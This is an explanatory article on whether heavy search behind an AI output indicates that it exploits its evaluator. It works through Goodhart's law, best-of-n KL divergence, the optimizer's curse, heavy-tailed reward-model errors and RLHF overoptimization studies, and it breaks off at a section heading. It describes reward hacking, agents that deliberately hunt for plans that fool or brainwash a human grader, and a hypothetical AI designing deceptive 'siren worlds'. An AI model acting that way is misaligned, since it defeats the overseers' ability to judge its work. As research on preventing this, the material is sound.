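# Does heavy search behind an AI output signal that it exploits its evaluator?

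## What does it mean to say that much search lies behind an output?

In machine learning, an evaluator assigns the scores that developers use to select an AI system's outputs or train the system. It may be a suite of tests, a program, a judge (usually a second language model that grades the first) or a reward model (a neural network trained to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer). Evaluators are imperfect, so a system can get a high score through an evaluator's error instead of through good work, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming. A common worry is that this becomes more likely the harder someone optimizes for a high score.

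Suppose a developer wants a program that counts the days between two dates and has written twenty tests for it. On Monday, a language model writes one program, which passes all twenty. On Tuesday, the model writes a thousand programs, and the developer tests them all and keeps the one with the best result, which also passes all twenty. The two programs could even have identical code, but only Tuesday's has a search behind it. The question is whether that history gives the developer a reason to trust Tuesday's program less.

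The number of tests passed is the proxy score, which stands in for what the developer wants. The program's true value is how well it counts days for the dates its users will enter. Suppose none of the twenty tests spans a leap day. A program that ignores leap years and still passes is a false positive, which is a bad output that the evaluator accepts. It is a false positive whether or not anything aimed at the gap in the tests. Another program might look up the twenty expected answers in a table it contains. This is exploitation, because the output scores well due to a flaw in the evaluator and not because of its true value.

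Exploiting an evaluator does not require intention. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an optimizer need not represent the evaluator's weakness, since preferring high scores can be enough to concentrate probability on it. A search that keeps only high scorers, and so repeatedly ends up with the leap-year bug, exploits the tests as surely as the lookup table does.

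### Ways of searching

Search here means any process that favours outputs with higher proxy scores. The simplest is Tuesday's procedure, best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the base policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score. The base policy is the model's distribution over outputs before any optimization against the evaluator. The draws are independent, so the evaluator's score for the first program has no effect on the text of the second.

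In iterative and evolutionary methods, new attempts build on earlier ones instead of being independent. In an iterative method, the model receives its score or a list of failed tests and revises its last attempt. In an evolutionary method, a controlling program keeps a pool of good candidates and prompts the model for variations on them. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. After each batch of scored outputs, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable.

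A developer can also revise the prompt without changing the weights, keeping whichever version scores better. Wahi describes a production system in which one such revision raised the pass rate a judge gave for "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt included the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's actual job was to identify defects, and its precision at that did not change.

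### Three claims that people run together

The claim that heavy search goes with exploitation can mean that, across many outputs, the share that exploit the evaluator rises with the search budget (the number of candidates, evaluator calls, steps or updates the search may use). It can also mean that, past some point, more search lowers the outputs' true value while their proxy score keeps rising, which is called overoptimization. Or it can mean that a particular output is suspect because a long search produced it. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others.

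A calculation with invented numbers shows how far apart they can be. Suppose 1% of the programs the model writes are correct, 0.1% are wrong but pass because of a gap in the tests, and the rest fail. In the first version, the evaluator reports only pass or fail, and best-of-n picks at random among the programs that pass. In the second version, speed also counts towards the score, and the programs that use the gap are the fastest, as they might well be if they look up stored answers. The table gives the chances that the returned program is correct and that it exploits the tests.

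| Programs drawn | Pass/fail only: correct | Pass/fail only: exploits | Speed counts too: correct | Speed counts too: exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 60.8% | 6.1% | 57.4% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.9% | 9.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

With pass/fail scoring, search multiplies the rate of exploitation by about ninety. It multiplies the rate of correct programs by the same factor, at the expense of the failures, and true value never falls. Nor does the length of the search cast any doubt on a particular program that has passed. One passing program in eleven exploits the tests, and that ratio is the same for a program that passed at the first attempt and for one picked from ten thousand. (In practice the developer does not know the rates, and a long search can itself be a hint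 that correct programs were rare.)

Once speed counts, all three claims hold. The share of correct programs peaks at about 72% near 240 draws and then collapses, and a passing program picked from a thousand has a 63% chance of being an exploit. The model and its mistakes are the same in both versions, and only the evaluator's ranking of exploiting programs against correct ones has changed. Wahi makes the same point with an evaluator that overrates every output by the same amount. It still ranks outputs perfectly, so true value cannot systematically decline under best-of-n, however large n gets.

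### From Goodhart's law to siren worlds

The underlying idea is older than AI. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Keith Hoskin reformulated this in 1996, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it in 1997 in the wording most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

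Goodhart's law, as usually stated, does not distinguish between optimizing a measure lightly and optimizing it to the limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model this difference in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They treat the measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy, keep only the top fraction of options by the measure, and ask what happens to the goal as that fraction shrinks. Shrinking the fraction corresponds to searching harder, since the best of a hundred draws typically lies somewhere around the top 1%. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm. Which version holds depends mostly on how common very large discrepancies are.

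Where large discrepancies are common, their rule of thumb is that if measure and goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% may already be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is about 14%, and choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Hardly any evaluator of open-ended work comes close to that, so if evaluators made large errors this often, even modest best-of-n sampling would be a bad idea. Developers use it with good results, which suggests that for many evaluators large errors are rarer.

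Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a milder case. When goal and discrepancy are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers falls to zero, but the goal keeps rising. If the two are independent and the goal has four times the variance of the discrepancy, then far out in the tail each extra point on the measure reflects about 0.8 points of the goal and 0.2 points of error. The measure becomes a poor guide to which of the top scorers is best, and its overestimate of the goal grows without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign because maximizing the measure still improves the goal. A growing gap between measure and goal therefore doesn't by itself show that the goal is getting worse.

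*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives an influential account of why the curve turns downward. It describes how optimizing too hard leads out of the range of typical outputs, and how a correlation that holds among typical outputs can fail among extreme ones.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong warned about the dangers of heavy search in his 2014 post "Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search". He imagined a malevolent AI that designs future worlds for human inspectors to approve. It would build a siren world, which looks irresistible on inspection but is horrible underneath. Armstrong argued that such worlds don't need a designer. If they are possible, a search through every possible world will find them, and they will rank near the top. So will marketing worlds, which hide no evil but rank highly because they are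 optimized to seem good, and may be poor in every other respect. A search through a thousand random worlds would almost certainly find neither kind, but it would also be unlikely to find a good world. Armstrong guessed that finding a good one might require searching a trillion.

A reader objected in the comments that even if the best-looking world is not the best one, it need not be worse than an average acceptable world. If looking good and being good were unrelated among the acceptable worlds, picking the best-looking one would be no worse than picking at random.

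The reply in the thread was about frequencies. Suppose that one world in 10^100 is acceptable, one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world, and the search always chooses a deceptive world if it finds one. Then a search through 10^101 or 10^102 worlds will very probably find an acceptable one and almost certainly avoid the deceptive ones, while a much longer search is likely to choose a deceptive one. This is a sound objection to the claim that high optimization is bad in itself. But if deceptive options are rarer than good ones and outrank them, as in the right-hand half of the table above, search does harm beyond some budget. Knowing that a search was long does not establish either condition.

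### Units for the amount of search

If there is such a budget, it needs a unit. The obvious one is the number of candidates, n, which is clear and easy to record for best-of-n. But n is a poor measure for comparing best-of-n with other search methods, because a search that learns from its scores gets far more out of each candidate.

Suppose the right answer is a string of twenty binary digits, and the evaluator reports how many are correct. Independent guessing takes about a million tries on average to find the answer. A search that flips one digit at a time, and keeps each flip that raises the score, finds it in twenty-one evaluator calls. Calls can be counted for every method, including reinforcement learning, but the example shows that twenty-one calls can involve very different amounts of selection depending on the method.

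One can instead measure how unusual the result is. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed taking the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, then calculating the base-two logarithm of one over that fraction. An outcome in the top thousandth then represents about ten bits of optimization. The best of n independent draws typically falls around the top 1/n, so log2(n) is a convenient estimate, which gives about 3.3 bits for ten candidates and about 10 for a thousand. "Good" has to mean a good proxy score here, so a program can reach ten bits as measured by tests passed and still be worthless.

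The measure leaves out effort. As one reader of Yudkowsky's post complained, it doesn't include the number of trials. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such proposals, imagined two buttons side by side, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Judged by outcome, pressing the first shows vastly more optimization, though both are equally easy to press. The measure also depends on a default. The review defines the quantity by the probability of doing as well without the optimizer, so someone has to specify what would have happened in its absence. The review ends without finding a version that also accounts for how much better one outcome is than another.

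For language models, the base policy is a natural default, and the usual measure of search is the optimized policy's KL divergence from it. This is the average, over outputs sampled from the optimized policy, of the logarithm of each output's probability under that policy divided by its probability under the base policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. If optimization has not changed the policy, the KL divergence is zero.

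Best-of-n has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Give each output a rank u between 0 and 1, the fraction of the base policy's outputs that score below it. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows that, for continuous scores, best-of-n multiplies the base density of an output by n times u to the power n − 1. For n = 10, the best outputs become ten times as likely and a median output becomes about fifty times less likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected outputs, or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

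| Candidates (n) | log2(n), bits | KL by the formula, nats | The same KL, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.40 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 3.62 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.91 | 8.5 |
| 60,000 | 15.9 | 10.00 | 14.4 |

Each tenfold increase in candidates adds only a little over two nats.

The formula is an upper bound, and the true KL divergence can be far lower. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved this after researchers had treated the formula as exact for years. Its simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Selection can at most return the better output every time, which gives a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when every output is so improbable that n draws are unlikely to contain the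 same one twice. Long open-ended answers usually meet that condition. With a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found the bound loose at around twenty draws.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives conditions under which equality does hold: there are infinitely many possible outputs, no two of them share a score, and the distribution of scores is continuous and strictly increasing. A test suite that reports only pass or fail badly violates the second condition, because it has only two scores to give.

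This matters for the programs in the first table, of which 1.1% pass. Once the search reliably returns a passing program, the KL divergence stops rising at log(1/0.011), about 4.51 nats, which is why the pass/fail columns stop changing. The formula would give 5.91 nats for a thousand draws and 8.21 for ten thousand. Beirami and colleagues also analyse a search that stops at the first output over a threshold. Its KL divergence is the logarithm of one over the pass rate, which is again 4.51 nats here, and it takes about 91 draws on average. So a developer who stops at the first pass and one who draws a thousand programs and picks among the passes get practically the same distribution of programs, even though the second search is eleven times as long.

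### Why equal KL is not equal search

KL divergence from the base policy works well as a measure of search within one method. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) plots true value against it and finds smooth curves for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning separately, but advises against using it to compare the two. Best-of-n stays close to the base policy, and even 60,000 candidates moved it only about 10 nats away. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from where the last one ended, and without a penalty for drifting, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning reached a given amount of optimization, or of overoptimization, at a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n did.

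Part of the reason is that KL divergence measures every change in the model's behaviour, including changes that have nothing to do with the score. A model that drifts into a different tone of voice can increase its KL divergence, perhaps by a lot, without getting better or worse at satisfying the evaluator. Conversely, Gao and colleagues note that a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence.

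Wahi gives a minimal example with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, of which the evaluator wrongly rewards one. A policy that shifts 0.280 nats towards one of the other outputs cuts the probability of the rewarded output from a third to 0.15. A policy that shifts 0.013 nats towards the rewarded output raises its probability to 0.4. The second policy exploits the evaluator more, even though it moved about twenty times less.

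Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy score itself as an alternative measure, since it is what is being optimized. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, though still not the same. But different evaluators' scores don't share a common scale, and a strong model can reach a high score with hardly any search.

Counts of training updates are worse for comparing runs, because one update may use a few dozen scored outputs or thousands, and may change the weights a little or a lot. The counts are mainly useful for tracking a single run over time.

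Reasoning tokens, the text a model produces while working towards an answer, are harder still to interpret. A model may try and discard a dozen approaches in a paragraph, or spend thousands of tokens on one long piece of arithmetic. The token count also doesn't distinguish a model that tests some of its attempts against the evaluator as it works from one that can only search against its own guess at what will pass. Wahi observes a similar problem with prompt edits, where one added line can change a model's behaviour drastically while a long addition does almost nothing.

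### Search that training has already done

All of these counts depend on when the counting starts. Yudkowsky noticed this with Deep Blue, the chess computer. Its programmers did their optimization once, while the machine had to search afresh in every game. Someone who looks only at the games or only at the programming sees just one of these two kinds of effort.

With language models, much of the work moves into the one-time part. Developers can train a model to imitate its own best-of-n outputs, and Beirami and colleagues list several projects that do this. They also list Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, whose makers used best-of-n outputs for further training. If the imitation is perfect and n was a thousand, the new model produces in one sample what the old one produced after a thousand draws and a thousand evaluations. The candidate count for that sample is one. The KL divergence is up to 5.91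 nats when measured from the original model and zero when measured from the new one.

Reinforcement learning stores search in the same way. Wahi says that an ordinary language model gives every permitted sequence of tokens some positive probability, so training rarely creates an output that was impossible before. Training makes behaviour common that was previously too rare to appear in any practical number of samples, and the behaviour is then available on every later task. A revised prompt that stays in use has a similar effect, but people can read the prompt.

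Training can have a large effect on exploitation. Suppose a model exploits a certain test suite once in 100,000 attempts. A best-of-1,000 search then has about a 1% chance of including an exploit among its candidates. If a long training run against similar tests raises the rate to one in ten, a single sample from the trained model is about ten times as likely to contain the exploit as the original model's entire search was. Someone who counts only the candidates drawn for this output would still record a search of length one, because that count leaves out the training.

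## Why would more search turn up more of the evaluator's mistakes?

An output can get a high proxy score because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it. Search selects on the score alone, so it favours both kinds of output. The outputs it returns therefore tend to be overrated, even if the evaluator is right on average and the search isn't aimed at its weaknesses. Whether they also tend to be worse depends on how common very large errors are and which outputs benefit from them.

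### The optimizer's curse

The decision researchers James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect in 2006 and named it the optimizer's curse. Suppose a company estimates the value of several projects, and each estimate is right on average. A project picked at random will, on average, be worth what the company estimated, but the project with the highest estimate will, on average, be worth less than its estimate.

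In their simplest example, every project has a true value of zero, and the estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one. If the company picks the project with the highest estimate, it overestimates that project's value by an average of 0.85 when choosing among three projects and 1.54 when choosing among ten.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that works for any distribution. It compares the project with the highest estimate (the winner) to the project with the highest true value (the best). The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best project's, and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. Because the estimates are unbiased, the best project's overestimate averages zero, so the winner's must average zero or more.

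The projects in Smith and Winkler's example are equally good, so choosing among them achieves nothing. AI outputs differ in quality, so here true value also varies, independently of the error but with the same standard normal distribution. The proxy score is the sum of the two, and its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.54, rising to 2.51 for a hundred draws and 3.24 for a thousand. Multiplying these averages by √2 gives the winner's expected score. Because true value and error have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any score.

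| Candidates (n) | Winner's expected score | Its expected true value | Overestimate | True value with a perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Going from ten candidates to a thousand more than doubles both the overestimate and the true value, so this is an instance of the benign Goodhart's law from the previous section.

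Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior expectation about how good the options are. In this model, that means halving every score. This corrects the developer's expectation of the winner but doesn't change which output wins, because the scores stay in the same order. The adjustment changes the choice only if the developer knows that some outputs' scores are less reliable than others. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from. If the developer guesses them badly, the adjusted score is another imperfect evaluator for the search to optimize.

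The curse is weaker when the options' true values vary widely, because the best option is then more likely to win on merit. (Smith and Winkler reported in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) that a simulation error had made the original article's figures for this wrong, but the pattern remained.) The curse is also weaker when the errors are correlated, because search can only select for errors that differ between the candidates. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the company then picks an overestimated option. If the errors always match, the winner's estimate is too high only half the time and is right on average.

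### When very large errors are common

With normal distributions, a very high score usually comes from a good output with a large error in its favor. In the model above, a score of 6 could come from a true value of 3 and an error of 3, or from an average output with an error of 6. The first combination is about 8,000 times as likely because an error of 6 is so rare.

Now suppose the error follows a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. This looks like a somewhat wider bell curve, but the chance of an error larger than x falls only in proportion to 1/x³. For a score of 6, an average output with an error of 6 is now eight or nine times as likely as an output with a true value of 3 and an error of 3. An output that scores 3 or 4 has an expected true value of about 1. The expected true value drops to 0.4 for a score of 10, which roughly one output in 900 reaches, and to 0.2 for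 a score of 20. A longer search therefore finds outputs that score higher but tend to be closer to average in true value.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that in such cases the benefit of selection eventually vanishes. As the score required for selection rises, the expected true value of the selected outputs falls back to that of the base policy. Their proof has three conditions:

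- The error is independent of the true value.
- The error is heavy-tailed, which means that the chance of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential function (the proof uses a slightly stronger version of this).
- True value has a finite mean, and very high true values are sufficiently rarer than errors of the same size.

They also prove an opposite result. If the chance of a large error falls faster than any exponential, as it does for normal errors, and true value is independent of the error and has no upper bound, then expected true value grows without bound as selection gets stricter. This is why the table above shows no decline. Both results describe limits, and neither gives the number of candidates needed to get close.

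Heavy tails also make KL divergence a less reliable measure of search. With the same t-distributed errors, suppose a policy matches the base policy except that once in a thousand samples it produces an output scoring above 10,000. Its average score is about 15 points higher than the base policy's, but its KL divergence is only about 0.02 nats, a tenth of best-of-2's. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. This holds even if error and true value aren't independent. If true value is light-tailed, such a policy is hardly any better than the base policy, so a developer who sees only a tiny KL divergence can't rule out that nearly all of the gain in score is error.

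But such a policy may be very hard to find. The base policy in this example writes an output scoring above 10,000 about once in a trillion samples, so best-of-n has no realistic chance of finding one. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to raise the score and the KL divergence together.

They looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The larger model's scores for 16,000 outputs from a chat model were roughly normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. Sampling gives little information about extreme scores, so they also searched for token sequences with very high scores, using an optimization method designed for attacking language models. The best sequence they found was a weak exploit, because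 a policy that used it 1% of the time would be more than 13 nats from the base policy and would gain only about 0.02 in average reward. A stronger attack might have found a better one, but the evidence so far suggests light tails.

Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization in reward models, which should not happen if the models' errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think it most likely happens because the errors aren't independent. Outputs that a reward model overrates may have features that make them bad, such as confident but unsupported claims.

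They give an example of how much independence matters. Suppose the evaluator is exactly right about very good and very bad outputs, but its scores for mediocre ones, with true values between −1 and 1, include a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. It is unbiased at every level of quality and its errors are light-tailed. But a mediocre output with a lucky score is about a million times as common as an output that deserves a score above 6. However long the search, the winner's expected true value never gets past 1. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0. It is in fact 1, because the better mediocre outputs need less luck, but their point stands.)

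### A rare flaw that gets the top score

Search can do harm without any continuous distribution of errors. It is enough that the evaluator has one flaw and gives its highest score to outputs that exploit it. If the base policy produces such an output with probability p, then n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, and best-of-n returns an exploit with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

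For p = 0.001, this probability is about 1% for ten draws, 10% for a hundred and 63% for a thousand. It is roughly n times p for short searches and reaches one half at about 0.69/p draws, which is 693 here.

Suppose the evaluator has no other flaws, true value follows a standard normal distribution, and an output that exploits the flaw is worth 0, the same as an average one. The expected true value of the top-scoring output is then 1.52 for ten draws, 2.27 for a hundred, 1.19 for a thousand and practically zero for ten thousand. It peaks at about 2.3 at around 140 draws, when the search still has an 87% chance of missing the flaw.

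This evaluator is wrong about one output in a thousand, so a developer who checks its scores on 500 sampled outputs has a 61% chance of finding no mistakes. Wahi warns that a class of errors can be too rare to affect a judge's measured agreement with reference labels and still dominate the outputs of a system optimized against that judge. Accuracy on ordinary samples is therefore weak evidence of how reliable the evaluator will be in a search that covers many more outputs than the developer checked.

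The p in the formula must be the probability for the particular task, and using an average over tasks can mislead. Suppose p is 0.01 on one task in ten and zero on the others, which also averages 0.001. A thousand draws will then find an exploit on nearly all of the vulnerable tasks and none of the rest, so the overall rate is about 10% rather than 63%, and more search adds almost nothing.

It also assumes independent draws. A search that learns from its scores may find a flaw much sooner if outputs that come close to exploiting it score a little higher, because the search then moves towards the flaw. If those outputs score badly, the search may move away from the flaw and never find it.

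### Does true value have to fall eventually?

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe the rise and subsequent fall of true value as "an inevitable property" of best-of-n and similar methods. Their theorem is more modest. It says that as n grows, expected true value either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. That leaves four possible regimes:

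- True value improves throughout.
- It improves at first and then declines, which they call reward hacking.
- It declines at first and then improves, which they call reward grokking.
- It declines from the start.

So even on its own terms, the theorem doesn't make a decline inevitable. It rules out curves that turn more than once.

Its assumptions are mostly about the search method. As n increases, the higher an output's score, the more its probability must grow relative to the others. Best-of-n meets this condition. The only assumption about true value is that it is bounded and not negative, which any rating on a fixed scale satisfies.

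That is not enough for the theorem to hold, as a simple example shows. Suppose that the lowest-scoring half of a model's outputs are bad, the next 40% are good, the next 9.99% are bad but persuasive, and the top 0.01% are good. The chance of returning a good output is 40% for one draw and 60% for three. It falls to 1% for a hundred draws, when the winner is almost always one of the persuasive bad outputs, and climbs back to 63% for ten thousand, so the curve turns twice. The theorem's conclusion does hold if average true value changes direction at most once as the score rises, for example because the evaluator is reliable up to some score and increasingly wrong above it. That may often be a reasonable description, but a developer has to check it. HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' method for choosing n from a sample of outputs with known true values, relies on the curve having a single peak.

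A sufficiently long search ends up with the outputs at the top of the evaluator's ranking, so the outcome depends on them alone. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and constructed a proxy score that matched true value except among the top scorers, where a higher score meant a worse response. When the flawed region was the top 5%, avoiding it already raised true value by about 10% at around 50 candidates. The flaw mattered this early because, by the rare-flaw formula, the winner of 50 draws comes from the top 5% in 92% of searches.

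Wahi compares two evaluators, A and B, in an example small enough to calculate exactly. A model can produce five outputs, and the evaluators make different mistakes about them.

| Output | Base probability | True value | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
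| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A is nearly right about the common outputs and overrates the two rare ones. B is right about almost everything, but gives its top score to the commonest output, which is worthless. Best-of-n gives these averages:

| Candidates (n) | A: score | A: true value | B: score | B: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
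| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

With A, a short search is very useful but a long one is harmful. With B, even choosing the better of two outputs is a mistake, and with eight candidates the result is as bad as it can be. Someone who knew only that a search had eight candidates couldn't tell whether its result was the best possible or the worst.

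Wahi also runs two other kinds of optimization on the same five outputs. The first, which stands in for training, can shift probability between the outputs in any direction, subject to a KL penalty. With A, true value peaks at about 0.67 and drops to 0.40 at the weakest penalty tried. The second, which stands in for prompt editing, can shift probability only along one fixed direction, up to a limit. With A, true value ends at 0.60, because the optimization can't concentrate entirely on output e. With B, it ends at 0.04. The tight limit helped with A, whose flaw was far from the model's usual behaviour, but not with B, whose flaw was already in the middle of it.

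### How much error can a given amount of search add?

Under one condition, there is a ceiling. Define the gap as a policy's average proxy score minus its average true value. If the evaluator's error always lies within a range of width M, Wahi shows that optimization can change the gap by at most

M × √(KL/2)

where KL is the policy's divergence from the base policy in nats. The derivation takes two steps. The average of a quantity with range M can change by at most M times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outputs. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then says that this distance is at most √(KL/2).

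In the five-output example, A's errors range from −0.10 to 0.90, so M is 1. For best-of-8, the KL divergence is at most 1.20 nats and the ceiling is 0.78, while the gap grows by only about 0.10. For best-of-100, the ceiling is 1.34, which exceeds the range of the errors, so the developer learns nothing from it. The bound is informative mainly for small amounts of optimization, where it guarantees that the evaluator is not much more wrong about the new outputs than about the old ones. It doesn't limit errors that were there from the start, like B's.

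The bound is also useful only if M is modest. The policy that occasionally scores above 10,000 has a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats, but its errors are so large that the bound would be at least a thousand points. Capping the evaluator's scores limits this damage, but Kwa and colleagues note that a cap distorts the goal when extreme results matter, as they do for an agent trading shares.

The error doesn't have to rise with distance just because its ceiling does. In Wahi's three-output example from the previous section, the policy that moved farther exploited the evaluator less. But if one set of policies includes another, the worst gap in the larger set is always at least as bad as the worst gap in the smaller one. Giving a search more options therefore can't make its worst possible result any better, although a particular search may not find that result.

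### Agents that look for the flaw

A capable system could also look for the evaluator's flaws deliberately, instead of only coming across them as it searches. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that some designs for advanced AI would give the system a reason to do so.

Turner considers an AI made of an actor, which proposes plans, and a grader, which evaluates them. Suppose the developers want diamonds. They build a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce, and they succeed in training the actor to want the highest possible grade. The actor then has no interest in diamonds for their own sake. If the grader is a simulated human, and some strange plan would manipulate that human into giving an absurdly high grade, the actor wants to find that plan most of all.

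He thinks such plans almost certainly exist. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the grader would have to avoid seriously overestimating any of them. The same problem affects an AI that evaluates every possible plan and carries out the top-rated one, which is the optimizer's curse in its strongest form.

If an exploit turns up once in a trillion samples, a thousand random draws have a one in a billion chance of including it. An agent that understands how the grader works might write the exploit on its first attempt. A count of candidates would then miss most of the work that went into finding it, as it does when the search happened during training.

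Turner's alternative is to give the AI the goal itself. He compares a child who wants his mother to judge that he works hard with a child who values hard work. Both might rate a few plans, pick the one that seems best, and make mistakes. But only the first child gains anything by finding a plan that fools the person judging it. The second would see being fooled as a failure, and would try to avoid situations where that was likely.

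One commenter replied that if systems that search for highly rated plans are useful, other developers will build them, so declining to build them is not a solution and researchers would still have to find out how to make them safe. Turner answered that he objects to making the grade the thing that the agent wants, not to planning itself.

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised two further objections in the essay's comments. Turner had imagined a grader made of humans with 5,000 years to think about each plan. Dai said that in their place he would spend the first 4,999 years improving his judgement without looking at the plan, and would then refuse to grade it if he still felt unsafe. Turner replied that this fails unless the whole procedure is robust to every possible input. That seems too strong as a general rule, since a grader that refuses most strange plans removes many of the exploits.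 However, a single remaining exploit is enough for an actor that can find it.

Dai's other objection is that misleading ideas may be common. People don't search through all possible plans, yet many still talk themselves into cults and destructive ideologies. An AI as capable as a whole society might need to search as much as that society does, and would then run into as many dangerous ideas, whatever its goals. Turner replied that he usually considers at most three plans at a time, and that many human failures involve other people who are trying to mislead. He accepted, though, that Dai's examples made dangerous ideas seem more common than he had thought. They disagree about the size of p, and if p is large, even a well-motivated agent has to worry about how much it searches.

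Critics also argued that Turner's alternative moves the problem to an earlier stage. Developers have to use imperfect feedback to instil the goal of making diamonds. If they mistakenly reward plans that produce pictures of diamonds, the AI may come to value pictures and later find excellent ways of making them. Turner thinks an agent's values can be imperfect without causing disaster, because the agent isn't trying to exploit them. His critics reply that an agent with slightly wrong values will still pursue the wrong thing as hard as it can.

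There is also a defence of approval-directed agents, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed and Turner's argument seems to rule out. These agents take the actions that their overseer would approve of. If an agent wants the overseer to approve after the fact, brainwashing the overseer would work very well. But the agent could instead judge each plan by what the overseer thinks now. The overseer, not yet brainwashed, would be appalled by a plan to brainwash them, so the agent would reject it. Some people seem to work this way. Someone who is proud of being honest, and admires a friend who values honesty, doesn't want to win the friend's approval by lying.

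This protects the overseer from manipulation that a plan would carry out later. It doesn't help if the description of the plan is itself misleading, which is the case Turner's argument is about. Since no human could assess every plan an AI considers, a learned model of the overseer would have to assess most of them, and that model would be an evaluator with errors of its own. Having the overseer approve single actions instead of long plans leaves far fewer options to search through. Turner accepts that this helps when the possible actions are few and simple, but thinks that if an action can be several paragraphs of text, some of the possible texts will be seriously misleading.

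## What happens to true value as a reward model is optimized harder?

In theory, true value can rise, level off or fall as a search gets longer, depending on the evaluator's errors. Researchers can't identify those errors by inspecting a trained reward model, so they optimize against it to different degrees and use a more reliable standard to measure how true value changes.

Human judgement is one such standard. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained a reward model on people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, then used reinforcement learning to optimize policies against it to varying degrees. People compared each policy's summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse. With the heaviest optimization, the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences.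 In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), people also judged that a policy had improved after 79 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning but was much worse after 158, although its proxy score kept rising.

The summarization researchers also ran best-of-n against several evaluators, including ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner with ROUGE than with the learned reward models, and at a much lower level. ROUGE matched human judgments about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained only by imitation, but about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from models trained with human feedback.

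### Replacing people with a gold model

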